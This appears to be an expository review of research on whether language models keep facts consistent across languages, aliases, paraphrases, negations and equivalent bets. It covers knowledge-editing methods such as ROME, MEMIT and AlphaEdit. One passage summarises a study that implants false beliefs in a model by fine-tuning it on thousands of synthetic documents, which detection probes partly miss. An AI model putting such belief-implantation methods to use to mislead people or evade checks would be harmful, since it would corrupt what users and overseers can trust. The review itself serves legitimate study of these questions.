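The middle column of percentages is a closure rate from English to Persian. It falls from 59.7% to 39.9% when the Persian training text never mentions the subject, so about 20 points of the apparent carry-over came from training on Persian text about the subject. Less training text does not explain the drop, since removing a similar amount at random did not lower the rate.

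Some knowledge does seem to transfer from English to Persian. The model without the subject sentences did 15.5 points better in Persian on facts it knew in English than on facts it didn't. If the facts it knew were simply easier to guess, the model with no Persian should show a similar gap, but its gap was only 3.4 points.

But removing every mention of Einstein also removes his Persian name, so the model has never read that name and can connect it with the English one only by working out how it sounds. The model is like a Pierre who had never come across the word "London" until someone asked him about the city. The 39.9% therefore measures how much knowledge transfers between the languages when the model has had almost no chance to learn that the two names refer to the same person.

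The neutral sentences restored the Persian name without identifying what it referred to, and the model did even worse. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shallow representation of the name from Persian alone, or that so many repeated sentences harmed it. A useful further condition would keep the sentences that give both names and remove the rest.

Removing only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer leaves plenty of text that identifies the subject, and the closure rate is nine points higher. But accuracy also rises by almost six points on facts the model got wrong in English, which suggests that it learned many answers from neighbouring Persian sentences.

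The closure rate was much higher for subjects that appeared often in English. With all Persian mentions removed, the model did little better than the model without Persian on subjects that the English text mentioned fewer than 1,000 times, but its closure rate was 46% to 51% on those with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions. The rate was 25.0% for facts about Iranian and other Persian-speaking subjects, compared with 41.5% for the rest, but only about 24 facts in the first group counted as known in English, so the 25.0% is about six facts. When Oji and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, the Persian-speaking group had the higher rate, 55.2% compared with 48.7%, because a Persian name is then a strong clue to the answer.

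### Training for the same answer in every language

If knowledge doesn't carry over between languages by itself, developers can train a model to answer consistently. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing so. They built a set of 58,807 facts in 12 languages, from English to Swahili, with each fact written as a question with four options. Before the extra training, OLMo 2 7B got 1.7% of the test facts right in all 12 languages, and Qwen 2.5 7B got 5.3%. These figures are low mainly because a wrong answer in any one language rules out the fact. If OLMo's answers in different languages were independent, its accuracy of about 44% would give a figure under 0.01%, so much of its knowledge must be shared by several languages.

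The table gives the results for Qwen. The last column comes from a separate set of questions without options, in seven of the languages.

| Extra training | Right in all 12 languages | Right without options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 47.7% |
| Learning the right answers (SFT) | 8.7% | 50.5% |
| Matching probabilities across languages (DCO) | 11.8% | 47.1% |
| Following the model's own English answers (CM-Align) | 6.9% | 53.3% |
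| Rewards for right answers, with a bonus for all 12 (GRPO) | 7.7% | 57.1% |

DCO more than doubled the share of facts answered correctly in every language but did not improve recall without answer options. Von Rad and colleagues think it mostly shifts probability among answers the model can already reach, which doesn't help when no options are given. GRPO gave the largest gain in free recall on Qwen. CM-Align did better on OLMo, which learned mostly from English, gaining 11.8 points. No method was best at everything, and even with the best one, Qwen was wrong in at least one language on 88% of the facts.

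Training on translations did not help either. Von Rad and colleagues trained both models on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly talks in several languages, and free recall fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. Ai and colleagues also found that parallel sentences did little for consistency, while training that aligned individual words or mixed languages within a sentence improved it more. Perhaps models need training that connects the names themselves, though the two studies differ too much in their models and training for a direct comparison.

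### How much a model resembles Pierre

Most of the failures in these studies are gaps rather than contradictions. Liu and colleagues checked only whether the right name appeared in the answer, so an answer can fail by being false, by naming the right thing in the wrong language, or by saying nothing relevant. Only a false answer might conflict with the model's answer in the other language. Pierre, by contrast, accepts a claim in French and rejects it in English.

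Even when a model gives different answers in two languages, both can be correct. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages. Three of the four were larger than any model in the other studies, and the largest was Llama 4 Maverick. Manev compared how often each answer came up in each language, using a distance that is zero when the frequencies are identical. The average distance was 0.41 for occupations and 0.13 for capitals. Someone can have two occupations, or two nationalities, so a model may give one in English and the other in Bulgarian and be right both times.

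Manev also told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the perspective of someone from Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers moved closer to those it gave in that country's language. The model could therefore produce at least some of those answers in English, and the language of the question had influenced which answer it gave. Larger models evidently have this problem too, though none of these studies covered the leading models of late 2026. An earlier study by Omer Goldman and colleagues, cited by Oji and colleagues, found that larger models recall more facts but are not much better at transferring them between languages.

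Whether a model is like someone who has never learned that London is Londres depends on its training. OLMo 2 1B couldn't translate either name in either direction for 41% of the combinations, and many of its failures may well be like Pierre's. The model trained without Einstein's name in Persian is even closer to Pierre's case, because the experiment withheld the identity from it. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B are probably more like a bilingual person who knows that London is Londres but still can't recall in one language what they know in the other. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the alignment test was lenient and may have missed subjects that these models can't translate.

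To find a model in Pierre's position, an experimenter would need to ask in French whether a claim is true, ask the same question in English, and ask the model to translate the subject's name, each in a separate conversation. A model that answered yes in French and no in English, and could not translate the name, would be in that position. Lewis's defence would then apply, because both answers could be true in a world where the names belonged to different things. If the model could translate the name, the defence would fail, because one city can't be both pretty and not pretty in any possible world.

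## Editing a fact and checking it under other descriptions

A model that answers correctly in both French and English may have learned the fact separately in each language. Knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in the weights of a trained model, offers a way to rule this out. Developers want it mainly to correct mistakes and outdated facts without retraining the model, but it can also be used to test closure. The experimenter inserts a new fact under one description and then asks for it under others. The new fact is often false, so the training text is unlikely to contain it, and a model that gives it under a second description most likely got it from the edit.

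However, the experiment tests the editing method as well as the model. An edit is more abrupt than ordinary training, so facts learned from text may spread to other descriptions even if an edited fact does not.

### How an edit attaches to a name

Many editing methods first locate weights that seem to store a fact and then change them directly. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe the procedure using the false fact that Apple developed the browser Chrome:

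1. The model reads "Chrome", and the method records the activity at the name's last token in one layer. This is the key, k, which represents Chrome.
2. A matrix of weights, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which carries what the model has stored about Chrome, including that Google developed it.
3. The method searches for a new value, v*, that makes "Apple" a likely continuation of "Chrome was developed by".
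4. It adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k = v*.

The smallest change that achieves this is

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k·k)

and its effect on any other key, k′, is

(W + Δ)k′ = Wk′ + (v* − Wk)(k·k′) ÷ (k·k)

So the edit affects another expression in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. If k·k′ is 0.9 times k·k, the value shifts by 90% of the full amount, and it doesn't shift if the keys don't overlap. Actual methods refine this basic edit. ROME changes one layer, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can handle many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect unrelated knowledge.

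An edit can therefore carry over to an alias if the model represents both names similarly. This is plausible, since different names for one thing form clusters in Llama-2 7B, most clearly in an early layer, and these methods usually edit early layers. The edit is less likely to carry over to a description. The phrase "the founder of Paisley Park Records" refers to the musician Prince, but its last token belongs to the name of his record label, so its key probably overlaps little with the key for "Prince". The model may work out that the founder is Prince only in a later layer, after the computation has passed the edited weights. Writing "Prince" before answering would avoid this problem.

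The same reasoning predicts that an edit may not carry over to the converse of the edited fact. Editing the key for Chrome doesn't change the key for Apple, so the model may still give the old answer when asked which browser Apple developed. Models trained on ordinary text often fail to reverse facts in a similar way.

### Giving Prince a brother

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the standard test of how far an edit spreads. The paper's main example gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and illustrates six criteria.

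| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession |
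| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Only some of these are tests of closure. The alias and the description are other ways of referring to Prince, and the question about Carminowe's sibling tests the converse of the edited fact. But logical generalisation also covers consequences that do not restate the edit, such as new aunts and uncles after a change of mother. Compositionality I combines the edit with a separate fact about Carminowe. The last two criteria check that the edit has not changed too much.

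Cohen and colleagues took facts from the Wikidata database: 2,000 recent ones, 1,000 about randomly chosen things and 1,000 about popular ones. They scored only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The alias score is therefore a closure rate, the share of these questions for which an edit made under one name also held under an alias.

Cohen and colleagues edited four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Edits carried over to aliases at least 86.8% of the time with every model and method, but much less often in the other tests. The table gives averages for GPT-2 and includes MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the edits.

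| Question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject under a description | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Logical consequences | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |

In a sample of 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or something wrong or irrelevant. An old answer can still be true after the edit. Tyka Nelson, for example, is still Prince's sister, but an answer to the question about the founder's siblings is scored as correct only if it includes Carminowe. The same rule applies to the alias question, so it does not by itself explain why the models did so much better with aliases.

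Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On popular subjects, GPT-3 then scored 100% on aliases and 65.6% on descriptions, but only 31.0% on logical consequences. It declined to answer in 49 of the 100 responses on logical consequences that they examined.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have repeated parts of RippleEdits with newer methods and models. Nearly all of them use its popular subjects.

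Park and colleagues made 100 separate edits and found that AlphaEdit scored perfectly on aliases but zero on reaching the subject by description. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested 120 edits, chosen so that 73 had description questions. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also tested edits one at a time, while *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied 839 in sequence.

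| Test | Aliases | Descriptions | Logical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (Park and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT (Park and colleagues) | 13.1% | 0% | 18.8% |
| ROME on LLaMA2-7B (Cao and colleagues) | 73% | 4% | Not reported |
| MEMIT on LLaMA2-7B (Cao and colleagues) | 79% | 3% | Not reported |
| MEMIT on Llama 3 8B (Dong and colleagues) | 75.7% | Not separate | 18.6% |
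| AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B (Huang and colleagues) | 62.6% | Not separate | 60.5% |

Park and colleagues don't report how many questions are behind the contrast in the first row, which would otherwise be the clearest result in this literature. In RippleEdits, 100 edits to popular subjects come with an average of about 470 alias questions, 390 description questions and 260 logical ones. Some edits have no description questions, and screening out questions the model could not answer before the edit would reduce the numbers further. If the 0% came from 390 independent questions, the true rate would very probably be below 1%, but with only ten it could be as high as 26%.

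The 100% also calls for some caution. When Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3 on another benchmark, the edited model got 97.3% right in the original wording and 88.7% in paraphrases, so a perfect score on hundreds of aliases would be surprising, even for single edits. The 13.1% for MEMIT is also far below the scores in the other studies, so something about the set-up must affect the results a great deal.

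An edit might also change the answer for an alias only because it changes the answer for many names. After the same 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit had preserved only 31.0% of the neighbouring facts the researchers checked. Their method, SUIT, removes from the key whatever many names have in common. It preserved 74.2% and still scored 100% on aliases in the test of 100 edits, which suggests that the alias result does not depend on changing answers indiscriminately.

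Cao and colleagues provide better evidence that these edits seldom carry over to descriptions, because each of their description scores is based on at least 73 edits. On GPT2-XL, both ROME and MEMIT scored 0%. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they do not report leaving out questions that the model could not answer before the edit. A model that never knew who founded Paisley Park Records would fail even if the edit had worked, and its failure could be a Frege case.

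Two methods that adjust the model's activity while it runs, instead of its weights, scored between 24% and 45% on descriptions. One of them, Cao and colleagues' MEGA, was trained on paraphrases of each edit and on prompts about the edit's implications, so some of its success may reflect extra training on related questions.

### When the model has the linking fact

Dong and colleagues tested whether missing background knowledge explains the failures on logical consequences by keeping only questions whose linking facts the model could supply itself. With a variant of MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised the logical score only from 19.3% to 19.5%. Putting the linking fact in the prompt raised it to 33.1%. So on most of these questions, the model did not use information it had.

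They propose editing the consequences as well. ChainEdit takes rules from a database, such as "a person's mother is their father's spouse", and has the model work out which other facts should change. It then edits them all together, which raised MEMIT's logical score on Llama 3 from 18.6% to 58.7%. The model's answers become more consistent mostly because each consequence is stored separately. Separate edits also explain the 60.5% that Huang and colleagues report for AlphaEdit, since they gave every method related facts to edit alongside the main one. More than a third of alias questions still failed.

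Prompts can also supply the reasoning. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed facts such as who wrote *Misery*, then asked questions that depended on them, such as the author's citizenship. The 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna got 12.2% right after an edit with ROME and 20.6% with the new fact in the prompt. It got 87.3% when the prompt also contained worked examples that split such questions into steps. But the format of the prompt matters. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a prompting method called IKE produced the edited fact over 90% of the time under the original name but at most 5% under an alias.

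### Facts implanted through thousands of documents

An edit gives a model a fact in one sentence, whereas people and models usually learn a fact from many texts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) imitated this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a world in which a false claim is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and stated the claim along with supporting details and consequences.

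They measured generality in three ways, without asking for the claim directly. The model completed practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven; answered questions about the claim's consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries; and made rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

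Across 24 false claims, the synthetic documents usually changed the model's behaviour in all three tests, though less reliably when a claim contradicted basic science. A persuasive prompt also usually changed it in all three. AlphaEdit did not, even though the researchers also split the full description of each false world into single sentences and edited those in. In these tests, facts from documents spread further than edited facts.

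Training on documents also produced more robust answers than prompting did. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly held to it unless it was absurd. The trained models were not always consistent, though. One that was trained on documents describing an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

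Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probe classified most claims implanted through documents as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them. However, it missed all the invented events set after the model's original training and three of the five set before it.

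These results are better evidence about what the training documents covered than about closure. With 40,000 documents, the model has probably read the false claim in many wordings, along with some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description, as we would expect if the model learned partly from seeing the claim in many settings. A test of closure would have to leave one of the subject's names out of every document and then use that name in the questions.

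### What an edit leaves open

A low score on logical consequences counts against a model only if there is a right answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often there isn't one, because a new fact does not settle which other beliefs should change. If we learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If we learn that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we can't infer where they live instead. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by picking the possible world most like our own in which the new fact is true, but they have no agreed way of measuring likeness.

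Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different beliefs, so we can't judge a model's response to an edit without knowing what else it believes. An editing method also forces the new answer without giving the model a source or context, whereas someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London could ask whether it has moved or whether the speaker is joking.

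Two examples in RippleEdits conflict. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should not change who Prince's mother is. But one of their example rules for generating questions about logical consequences says that the mother of someone's sibling is also that person's mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. Either could be right, depending on whether Carminowe is a full brother or a half-brother. Dong and colleagues face the same ambiguity with fathers. If Alice becomes Carol's sibling, Alice may acquire Carol's father or Carol may acquire Alice's, and their rules allow for both.

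Hase and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building a small world in which the right response is known. They generated sentences from Wikidata with fixed dependencies, such as between where people studied and their occupations, then trained a language model from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model on the same sentences. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a related fact is true. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from it, so editing methods also fall short when the correct revision is known.

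The objection doesn't apply to converses. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, whatever else is true and whoever said so. No rational subject who understands the word "sibling" could accept one and reject the other. The same goes for a sentence and its double negation.

An alias avoids this problem only if the subject accepts that Prince is Prince Roger Nelson. Anyone who doesn't is in Anna's position, and could rationally believe that Carminowe is Prince's brother but not Prince Roger Nelson's. The same condition applies to translations, because of cases like Pierre's.

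With a description, the model must also still accept that the description fits. Someone else could have founded Paisley Park Records, and a sufficiently strange fact about Prince might be a reason to doubt that he did, but a new brother is not. If the edited model still says that Prince founded the label, it has the information it needs to name the founder's brother. An experimenter could check this by asking about Prince's brother, the label's founder and the founder's brother in separate conversations. Relations with only one right answer, such as a person's mother, would be better still, because when there are several, a true answer like "Tyka Nelson" can be counted as a failure.

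None of these studies reports separate scores for the questions that meet these conditions. The original tests by Cohen and colleagues come closest for descriptions, because they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. To answer the question about the founder's family, GPT-2 presumably had to connect the label with Prince, unless it had learned about the founder's family directly. After successful edits with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-2 failed on about 60% of the retained questions.

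## Paraphrases, negations and equivalent bets

"*Homeland* premiered on Showtime" and "*Homeland* originally aired on Showtime" mention the same programme and channel in the same order, and differ only in the words for the relation. If a model completes one sentence correctly and the other wrongly, neither an unfamiliar alias nor the direction of recall can be the reason. If a model's knowledge is closed under any kind of redescription, it should be closed under paraphrase.

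### From ParaRel to GPT-4.1

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the same answer when a prompt is paraphrased. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For place of birth, the patterns include "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y". The researchers filled in X, hid Y, and had models such as BERT choose the missing word from a list of candidates. They measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer, leaving out relations such as shared borders, where a country can have several neighbours. Consistency is the share of pairs of patterns for the same fact on which the model gives the same answer. A fact with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs.

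BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1%. It got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard pattern but only 29.5% with every pattern, so for about two fifths of the facts it seemed to know, at least one rewording produced a wrong answer.

A model can easily be consistent without knowledge. A program that always gives the most common answer for the relation is perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give the same answer to paraphrases, which raised its consistency on other relations from 58.2% to 64.0%. Without the accompanying ordinary language training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. A closure rate avoids this problem because it counts only facts that the model initially got right.

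Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a similar test on 13 later models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, using open questions instead of gaps to fill. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question in several ways. The researchers then discarded any version that either GPT-4.1-mini or a second model trained to detect entailment classified as different in meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with these classifications 92% to 98% of the time.

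On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and an average of 37.4% across all the wordings. It looks stable, but it got only 25.0% right in every wording, so it missed about a third of the facts it had first got right at least once. This standard is strict, because each extra wording is another chance to fail. A milder one takes the most common result across the wordings. By that standard, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its right answers and corrected 7.2% of its wrong ones. Since it had more wrong answers to correct, the two nearly cancel out:

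- lost: 11.3% of 38.3% = 4.3 points
- gained: 7.2% of 61.7% = 4.4 points

GPT-4.1-mini had judged every retained rewording to mean the same as the original question. Yet it answered every rewording correctly for little more than half of the SimpleQA questions it got right in the original wording. Since it had accepted the equivalences, its errors on the rewordings are failures to use them, not instances of Frege's puzzle.

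In many of these changes, the model answers one wording and declines the other. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 63.6% of the reworded ones, and it gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers to the reworded questions. Such changes are gaps, and some may reflect how cautious the wording makes the model rather than what it can recall.

### Wording, noise and meaning

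Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that results varied much less when another model judged the answers by their meaning. Stricter methods had marked correct answers wrong for using a synonym. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related problem in multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it assigns to each option. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase narrowed the differences between English and Spanish scores, even for models with 120 billion parameters. Faghih and colleagues had four models judge the factual answers and required at least three to agree, so strict matching of wording can't explain their results.

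Another source of variation is chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model is right with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two answers to the same wording then disagree about whether they are right at an average rate of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and answers to different wordings disagree at a rate of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference between these rates is

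(p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, answers to different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Answers to the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, so the rewording adds only nine percentage points.

Faghih and colleagues removed the randomness by having each model always give its most likely answer. Any change in the answer must then come from the wording, but the wording's effect may be very small. A model that slightly prefers the right answer under one wording and slightly prefers a wrong one under another will give the right answer every time under the first and the wrong one every time under the second. Asking each question many times with randomness would distinguish a slight shift from a large one.

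*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models a table of gene-expression results and repeatedly asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models, two similar prompts produced lists with almost no genes in common. Each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to treat them as different requests.

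The same doubt applies to some of ParaRel's patterns, which Elazar and colleagues call quasi-paraphrases because they are not strictly equivalent. Someone can be born in one place and be native to another in the sense of belonging there. But BERT-large predicted that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam and native to Madagascar, and the second answer is wrong even in this looser sense of "native". Where a difference in meaning could matter, an experimenter can check whether one sentence could be true while the other is false. If so, the pair does not belong in a test of closure.

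### A claim and its negation

Anyone who gives a claim a probability of 35% should give its negation 65%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and whether it would not. The model gave 35% and 88%, which add up to 123%.

Philosophers and economists explain what is wrong with this by turning the probabilities into prices. Suppose the model will pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a blockade, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't:

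- cost of both tickets: $0.35 + $0.88 = $1.23
- payout if there is a blockade: $1 + $0 = $1
- payout if there isn't: $0 + $1 = $1

The model loses 23 cents whatever happens. A set of bets like this, each acceptable on its own but certain to lose money together, is called a Dutch book. If the probabilities add up to less than 100%, the model loses by selling the tickets instead. Gemma 4 31B gave 15% and 80% for the same two claims, so it would sell both tickets for a total of 95 cents and have to pay out a dollar.

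Being out by one percentage point would also allow a Dutch book, though a very cheap one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure the size of the violation. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, their measure is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a standard kind of automated betting market that used the model's probabilities as its prices. If p and q are the probabilities the model gives to a statement and its negation, V is zero when p + q = 1. The same error produces a larger V when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A pair counts as a failure if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for probabilities of 50% and 60%. Gemini's answers about Taiwan give V ≈ 0.08.

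By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of negations of prediction-market questions and 52% of negations of questions based on news articles. It failed about as often on paraphrases, at 56% and 53%. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to make them consistent with each other. The adjustments improved consistency on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve the forecasts or consistency on other rules. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests.

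Filbry and colleagues tested two more recent models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4, and an older one, Qwen 2.5. They used ten negations, ten paraphrases and ten series of claims in which each claim was more demanding than the last, so its probability should never have been higher. Yet Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases.

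This exaggerates the problem, because any difference counted as a violation and the answers included some randomness. Gemini gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% to someone else winning, which counts as a violation here but would pass the test with a threshold of 0.01. Some of the pairs are also not exact equivalents. One uses Elon Musk being removed as Tesla's chief executive as the negation of his still holding the job in January 2027, but he could resign. Another equates courts blocking restrictions on postal ballots with courts striking them down, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini's answers to that pair are still inconsistent, because it gave 35% to the restrictions being struck down, the more demanding claim, and only 30% to their being blocked.

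When the questions were asked in sequence in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that their separate answers share. The first conclusion seems right. But in the same chat, a model can see its earlier answer and only has to repeat it or subtract it from 100%. It would do this equally well without a settled view of Taiwan beforehand, so only separate chats can test whether it has such a view.

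### One threshold stated in three ways

People also express beliefs through what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients who may have chronic kidney disease, with their age, weight and medical history
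- partly played games of Werewolf, in which one player may secretly be a werewolf
- social science experiments, where the model has to say which of two conditions produced the higher average result

For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 stated four decision thresholds in three ways each. These three instructions, for example, are equivalent:

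1. Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
2. Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
3. Decide whether to accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Let z be the probability of disease. The bet is worth accepting if 4z > 1 − z, or z > 1/5. The screening decision gives the same inequality, because the expected loss is 4z from failing to screen and 1 − z from screening. In general, a ratio of r to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1), and the study used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

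Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, and that the model's answers are noisy readings of it. For a decision, let p be the probability that the model acts, for example by screening or betting. Then

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β log(z ÷ (1 − z))

The number α sets how high z must be before the model is more likely than not to act. The number β, which must be positive, sets how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that point. The researchers estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. On new cases, they calculated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

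They judged the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order, and guessing would give about 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the strongest models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, scored much lower, though their decisions still tended to follow z loosely. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

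A high score in this test does not establish closure by itself, because each prompt has its own α. Suppose a patient's z is 0.25 and the stated threshold is 20%. If a model acts at 20% when told the costs but at 40% when offered the bet, it will screen the patient but decline to bet that the patient is ill. The formula can predict both decisions from the same z, even though the model has treated equivalent instructions differently.

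A stricter version of the test uses the same α and β for all three ways of stating a threshold and adjusts only for the threshold itself. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to decisions under two of the three and used it to predict decisions under the third. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate, with R² between about 60% and 80%, even when the new cases came from a different domain. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below the original results. The weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, as a cautious gambler might. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly lacked such differences, so its decisions were nearly closed under these redescriptions.

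This can be compatible with the incoherent probabilities that Filbry and colleagues found, because the tests measure different things. A five-point difference between two answers breaks a rule of probability but barely changes the order of cases from least to most likely. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar distinction: an agent can act reliably on its beliefs even if they do not form a proper probability distribution.

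The results also provide little evidence about knowledge stored in the weights. However the question was worded, the prompt contained the patient's details, the game so far or the description of the experiment, so the model never had to recall the case. It did draw on general knowledge, such as how age affects the risk of kidney disease. Every prompt also included an instruction to give reasoning before the answer.

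### Reasoning before answering

A model's knowledge might be closed immediately, so that it answers correctly under every description without writing anything first, or only on reflection, after it has had a chance to reason. Faghih and colleagues compared the two by running Qwen 3 models with and without their reasoning mode.

| Qwen 3 32B | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, right in the original wording | 65.2% | 81.8% |
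| TruthfulQA, right in every wording | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| SimpleQA, right in the original wording | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| SimpleQA, right in every wording | 1.6% | 0.8% |

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share of originally correct answers that held in every wording rose from 68% to 85% with reasoning, though the reasoning results cover fewer questions. The model knew only a few dozen SimpleQA answers, too few for a reliable comparison of that kind. Across all the SimpleQA questions, most of which the model couldn't answer, reasoning did not make the results more consistent. The result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings 20.5% of the time with reasoning and 15.0% without.

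Reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average when researchers forced them to leave their reasoning blank. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps models find facts they have stored, rather than leading them to try more varied answers or infer facts they never stored. For example, recalling a band's early history in Manchester could help a model recall another fact about the band.

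*Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports this with experiments that gave models many attempts at each question. With reasoning, models found answers that they could almost never find without it. Part of the gain came from the extra computation that writing more words allows, and part from recalling related facts. Most of it did not come from breaking questions into steps. Recalling facts can also do harm, since models were less likely to answer correctly when they had made up facts while reasoning.

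A model can also reword the question for itself. Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write several paraphrases before answering, and six gave more correct answers on SimpleQA. The gains were small, and some may have come from guessing more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers, which is better evidence that the paraphrases helped it recall facts.

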